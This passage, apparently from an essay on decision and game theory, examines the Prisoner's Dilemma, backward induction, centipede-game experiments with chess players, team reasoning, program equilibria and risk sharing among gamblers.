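| Ann cooperates | 10, 10 | 0, 11 |
| Ann defects | 11, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Ben cooperates, Ann gets 11 by defecting and 10 by cooperating. If he defects, she gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is therefore better for her whatever he does. The same is true for him, so they end up with 1 each when they could have had 10 each. Differing beliefs were the problem in the court case, but Ann and Ben agree about every fact.

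Now suppose that their rationality is common knowledge: both are rational, each knows this, each knows that the other knows it, and so on. Ann may have wondered before what Ben would do, and now she is sure that he will defect. But defecting was already her best choice, whatever she expected him to do.

The utilities already include any friendship or guilt, so the dilemma doesn't go away just because people care about more than themselves. If Ann would feel bad enough about betraying Ben, she wouldn't get 11 from it and they would be playing a different game. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, points out that people who put their own families first face the same problem, and that even pure altruists can face a version of it, since the dilemma requires only that people have different aims.

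### Self-defeating theories

Parfit calls a theory self-defeating if following it, or trying to, makes people worse at achieving the aims it gives them. As Adams (1989) explains, the failure is direct if it comes from doing what the theory recommends, and indirect if it comes from trying to follow the theory or being disposed to. It is individual if one person's adherence is enough to cause it, and collective if it happens when everyone adheres. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a theory on which each person should do what is best for herself is directly and collectively self-defeating.

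Parfit thinks true dilemmas between two people are rare, because each can usually respond later to what the other did. Dilemmas among many people are common. Each commuter gets to work faster by car, but if they all drive, each is slower than if they had all taken the bus. One driver can't change this by taking the bus, because the thousands of other commuters will hardly notice.

A defender of expected-utility theory can reply that it is a theory of individual choice and was never meant to guarantee good results for groups. Ann can choose only her own act, not whether both she and Ben cooperate, and the theory recommends the act that is better for her whatever Ben does. This answers the charge that the theory gives Ann bad advice, but the defender still concedes that making everyone more rational can leave everyone worse off.

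Individual self-defeat is harder to dismiss. *Rational Choice* (Sugden, 1991) discusses a puzzle by the philosopher Gregory Kavka. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight on Monday, you intend to drink a toxin on Tuesday afternoon. The toxin will make you ill for a day. Psychologists with reliable lie detectors will judge whether you have the intention. You get the money before Tuesday afternoon and keep it even if you don't drink the toxin.

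Rational Rachael knows that on Tuesday she will have no reason to drink the toxin, so she can't sincerely intend to, and she gets nothing. Irrational Irene believes that having formed an intention is a reason to act on it. She forms the intention, gets the million, drinks the toxin and is ill for a day. Each case involves only one person's aims, so Rachael can't blame anyone else for her result.

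She can say that the billionaire rewards a disposition, not an act. On Monday morning she would take a pill that turned her into Irene, so by her own theory she should become less rational if she can. Sugden thinks the puzzle bears on ordinary life, because people reveal some of their intentions through signals they don't control. Someone who means her promises and threats may therefore do better than someone who can only pretend to.

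### Reasoning back from the last round

Repeated meetings seem to make cooperation easier because Ann and Ben can reward or punish each other, but this fails if they know that they will play exactly ten rounds. In the tenth round, neither can be rewarded or punished later, so both defect. Nothing they do in the ninth round can change that, so they defect in the ninth as well, and so on back to the first. By this argument, called backward induction, each ends up with a total of 10 instead of 100. If they don't know how many rounds remain, the argument has no known last round to start from.

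In 1982 David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson showed, in *Rational cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma*, that a slight doubt about rationality can stop the unravelling. Suppose Ann assigns probability p to Ben playing tit for tat, which means cooperating at first and then copying her previous move. In a pessimistic case, she expects him to defect in every round if he isn't playing tit for tat. She compares defecting throughout with cooperating until he defects.

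| Ann's plan for ten rounds | Total if Ben plays tit for tat | Total if Ben always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Defect throughout | 20 | 10 |
| Cooperate until he defects | 100 | 9 |

Cooperating is better if 80p is greater than 1 − p, which requires only that p be above 1/81. Ben can work this out too, even if he isn't committed to tit for tat. Defecting early would reveal that he isn't committed and lose him the benefits of cooperation in later rounds, so he has a reason to behave like a tit-for-tat player until near the end. Kreps and his co-authors proved that, in equilibrium, the maximum number of rounds in which anyone defects depends on the size of the doubt but not on the length of the game. In a long enough game, the players therefore cooperate in almost every round.

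Sugden questions whether common knowledge of rationality makes sense in some games of this kind. In his example, Ann can stop at once, so that nobody gets anything, or pay £1 to make the bank give Ben £10. If she pays, Ben can stop or pay £1 to give her £10. If he pays, she has the same choice once more.

Ann would stop at her last move, since paying would only cost her £1. Ben foresees this, so he would keep his £10 rather than pay. Ann foresees that and stops at her first move, although they would each have had £9 if each had paid once. If Ben thought that Ann would pay at her last move with probability above 0.1, he would do better to pay too.

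To see that stopping is best, Ann must ask what Ben would do if she paid. But a payment would contradict the common knowledge they started with, so Ben would have to give up part of it. He might conclude that she is irrational, and he can't use a theory of rational choice to work out how likely an irrational Ann is to pay again. Sugden infers that anyone who assumes common belief in rationality is also assuming something about how irrational people behave.

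### Chess players and the centipede game

Experimenters have tested backward induction with longer versions, called centipede games. On each turn, a player can stop the game or pass. In the version below, the amounts at stake double with each pass.

| Where the game ends | First player gets | Second player gets |
|---|---|---|
| Turn 1 (first player stops) | $4 | $1 |
| Turn 2 (second player stops) | $2 | $8 |
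| Turn 3 (first player stops) | $16 | $4 |
| Turn 4 (second player stops) | $8 | $32 |
| Turn 5 (first player stops) | $64 | $16 |
| Turn 6 (second player stops) | $32 | $128 |
| Nobody stops | $256 | $64 |

Backward induction implies that the first player should stop at once and take 4 dollars, but students seldom do. In an early experiment with a four-turn version of the game, only one of 138 students took the money at every opportunity, according to Caltech.

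In *Field centipedes*, Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2009) had highly ranked chess players, who are used to thinking several moves ahead, play the centipede game against one another. Of the first players, 69 per cent stopped at once, including all 26 grandmasters. In their laboratory experiment, games between students and chess players ended at the first turn about ten times as often as games among students. Facing chess players presumably didn't make the students cleverer, so their beliefs about their opponents probably mattered.

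In *Checkmate*, Levitt, List and Sadoff (2011) closely followed the field experiment's design at two American tournaments and got nearly the opposite result. Only 3.9 per cent of 102 games ended at the first turn, and none of the 16 grandmasters who moved first stopped there. Nearly 45 per cent of games reached the fifth turn. Of the players who reached the sixth, 37 per cent passed, which cost them 64 dollars and gave the other player an extra 224.

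The same people played a game that tests backward reasoning without involving trust. Two players take turns adding a number from 1 to 9 to a running total, and whoever reaches 100 wins 10 dollars. The second player can always win by bringing the total to 10, then 20, and so on. In 57 per cent of pairs, one player brought the total to 10 and made no mistake afterwards. When players could add any number from 1 to 10, the winning totals became 1, 12, 23 and so on, and only 12.6 per cent of games began with the right move and continued without error. The fifteen people who played both versions perfectly had ten chances between them to stop the centipede game at the first turn and used none of them.

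So the chess players passed partly because passing earned more money, and not merely because they couldn't reason backwards. First players who passed at the first turn made 44.85 dollars on average, and Levitt and colleagues calculate that passing maximised expected earnings at every turn but the last. Someone who wanted to maximise expected earnings and knew how these people played would have passed at those turns too.

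The two studies remain hard to reconcile. Levitt and colleagues suggest that tournament players are used to cooperating, for example by agreeing to draws or to split prize money, but this should have affected the earlier players too. The players in Levitt's study also met the same partner in other games, but that can't explain the gap between the studies, because those who played the centipede game first stopped at once even less often. Perhaps each group judged its opponents correctly. If so, players in both groups may have maximised their expected earnings, but a pair of grandmasters in the earlier study shared only 5 dollars.

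### Reasoning from similarity

One way to justify cooperation is to keep the game the same but change how the players reason. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued that two rational players in identical positions must reach the same conclusion, so either both cooperate or both defect. Since mutual cooperation is better, he concluded that both should cooperate.

Gaifman objects that this argument undermines itself. If it works, Ann can conclude that Ben will cooperate, and then she does better by defecting. The argument also violates his principle of acyclicity, because Ann's reason for cooperating refers to her own choosing. He accepts a different argument, in which Ann has independent evidence that Ben's act tends to match hers. She can then treat her choice as evidence about his, as the agents of Meulemans and colleagues do. With the utilities above, cooperating has the higher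 expected utility if the probability of a match, averaged over her two options, is above 0.55. If mutual cooperation were worth 1,000 and the gain from defecting were still 1, an average above 0.5005 would be enough. The philosopher David Lewis thought that even mild similarity between the players would make the average that high.

But similar players don't necessarily make matching choices. Gaifman compares them to two identical coins tossed in separate rooms. Both land heads about half the time, but one coin's result gives no information about the other's. Ann would need a long record of matching choices to expect another match, and even then she would face the dispute over Newcomb's problem. The appeal to similarity therefore adds a belief that the players' choices are correlated and a disputed rule for using that belief.

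### Reasoning as a team

Sugden discusses a more radical change, starting from a game with no conflict of interest. Ann and Ben sit in separate rooms, each with a red key and a white key. If both press red they get £10 each, if both press white they get £100 each, and otherwise they get nothing. Obviously they should press white, but common knowledge of rationality doesn't imply this. Ann should press white if she thinks Ben will do so with probability above 1/11, but if she is convinced he will press red, she should too. Ben's choice depends in the same way on what he expects Ann to do, and the theory doesn't settle what either should expect.

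Sugden suggests addressing the advice to both players together, as a book on bridge can advise partners, rather than to one player, as a book on chess does. Bridge partners choose separately but want the same result. They can ask "What should we do?", pick the best combination, and then each do their part. For the two keys, the answer is white. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it is mutual cooperation, which gives the team 20 instead of 11 or 2.

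The philosopher Margaret Gilbert has argued that rationality alone gives individuals no reason to do their part in such a combination just because it stands out. Sugden replies that people who already see themselves as a team may not need a further reason. His reply is convincing for the two keys, because once Ann expects Ben to press white, pressing white also maximises her own expected utility. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, doing her part doesn't maximise it. However sure she is that Ben will cooperate, she gets 1 more by defecting, and if she cooperates and he defects, she gets nothing. In that game, supporters of team reasoning have to defend it as a rival to individual expected-utility maximisation.

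### Contracts and readable programs

Other remedies keep expected-utility theory and change the game. Suppose Ann and Ben agree that anyone who defects will lose 2 units of utility, and a court enforces this. Defecting now yields 9 instead of 11 against a cooperator, and −1 instead of 1 against a defector. Each therefore does better by cooperating whatever the other does, and if the agreement works, neither incurs the penalty.

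Parfit notes that setting up the court can itself be a dilemma. In a large group, each person benefits from an enforcement system whether or not she helps to create it, and her own help makes too little difference to be worth her effort. He thinks people often need moral motives to get started. For example, if they are trustworthy, each can promise to cooperate on condition that everyone else promises too. Unlike Rachael, Irene could make this promise sincerely. Refusing would stop the agreement from taking effect, so each person has a reason to join.

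Computer programs can replace the court if each can read the other's code. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed games in which players submit programs to act for them. Ann might submit a program that cooperates if the other program is an exact copy and defects otherwise. If Ben submits the same program, both get 10. If he submits anything else, Ann's program defects and he gets at most 1, so neither can gain by switching.

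The test for an exact copy is fragile, since one misplaced comma would make the programs defect. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), by Mihály Bárász and colleagues, describes programs that search for a proof that the other program will cooperate, and cooperate if they find one. Two such programs can cooperate even if their code differs. A theorem by the logician Martin Löb guarantees that the proofs exist, even though each program's cooperation depends on a proof about the other.

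With readable programs, Ben can respond to what Ann's program will do, and she can't change it after he has looked. Each player still chooses a program by maximising her own expected utility. But a pair of programs that always defect is also an equilibrium, so the players still have to settle on the better pair.

### When the payoffs compound

Abramowitz (2025), in *Capital Games and Growth Equilibria*, extends Peters's approach from single gamblers to games. Each player starts with some capital, receives payoffs in capital, and tries to maximise its average growth rate over time. Abramowitz shows that the equilibria of such a game are the Nash equilibria of an ordinary game where utility is the ergodicity transformation of capital (its logarithm, if gains compound).

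Maximising growth doesn't solve the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose that in each round mutual cooperation increases both players' wealth by 10 per cent and mutual defection by 1 per cent, while a lone defector gains 11 per cent and the other player gains nothing. A growth maximiser defects, since 11 per cent beats 10 and 1 beats 0. Abramowitz proves more generally that any equilibrium without randomising remains an equilibrium whatever the dynamics. But compounding makes the loss from mutual defection much larger. After 50 rounds of cooperation each player would have about 117 times her starting wealth, and after 50 rounds of defection only 1.6 times.

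The dynamics do matter when players randomise. Suppose Ann can keep her 100 dollars or bet them that Ben will show heads, which leaves her with 150 dollars if he does and 60 if he doesn't. Ben wins a small prize if she bets and he shows tails, or if she keeps her money and he shows heads. In equilibrium, he must make her indifferent between betting and not betting, so he shows heads with probability 0.44 if her wealth changes additively and 0.56 if it changes multiplicatively.

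Ben has to know Ann's dynamics to calculate this, and Abramowitz assumes that players know each other's dynamics. Abramowitz also sets aside personal attitudes to risk and takes the growth aim as an axiom, so Samuelson's objections to that aim apply to these players too.

### Sharing the winnings

Some arrangements can serve every member's own interest without anyone changing their aims. The coin described earlier adds 50 per cent to a gambler's wealth or takes away 40 per cent. Several gamblers could each stake everything on her own coin and share the total equally after every round. If two gamblers start with 100 dollars each, both will have 150 after one round if both coins land heads, 105 if only one does, and 60 if neither does.

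In a long series, each of the four possible pairs of tosses comes up about equally often. Four typical rounds therefore multiply each gambler's wealth by 1.5 × 1.05 × 1.05 × 0.6 = 0.992, and the growth factor for one round is the fourth root of this. With three gamblers there are eight combinations, so we multiply eight factors and take the eighth root.

| Gamblers | Factors over one typical cycle | Long-run growth per round |
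|---|---|---|
| One | 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.900 | −5.1% |
| Two | 1.5 × 1.05² × 0.6 = 0.992 | −0.2% |
| Three | 1.5 × 1.2³ × 0.9³ × 0.6 = 1.134 | +1.6% |

Each gambler's expected wealth grows by 5 per cent a round, as it would if she played alone. Sharing only narrows the spread of results, so it doesn't matter to someone whose utility is proportional to money, but it benefits anyone who is averse to risk. Sharing works only if the coins are independent, because if everyone bet on the same toss, they would all win or lose together.

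Sharing also helps gamblers who choose their stakes sensibly. Two gamblers who share and stake half their wealth increase it by about 1.2 per cent a round, twice the rate of a lone gambler who follows Kelly's rule and stakes a quarter.

A risk-averse gambler wants to be in the group before the coins land, but may want to leave it if she wins. Suppose that one of three gamblers wins and the others lose. She holds 150 dollars and they hold 60 each, so sharing leaves all three with 90 and costs her 60. If she leaves and keeps staking all her money alone, she will typically be worse off after eight rounds than if she had stayed. If she leaves and stakes only a quarter of her money each round, she will typically stay ahead for more than 50 rounds.

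The threat of exclusion may therefore keep a group together if its members would otherwise play recklessly, but it does little to deter a member who knows how to bet well alone. If everyone knows which round is the last, a winner has no selfish reason to share in that round, and by backward induction there may be no selfish reason to share in any earlier round either. The gamblers could prevent this by having all winnings paid into a joint account, so that no member could walk away with 150 dollars.
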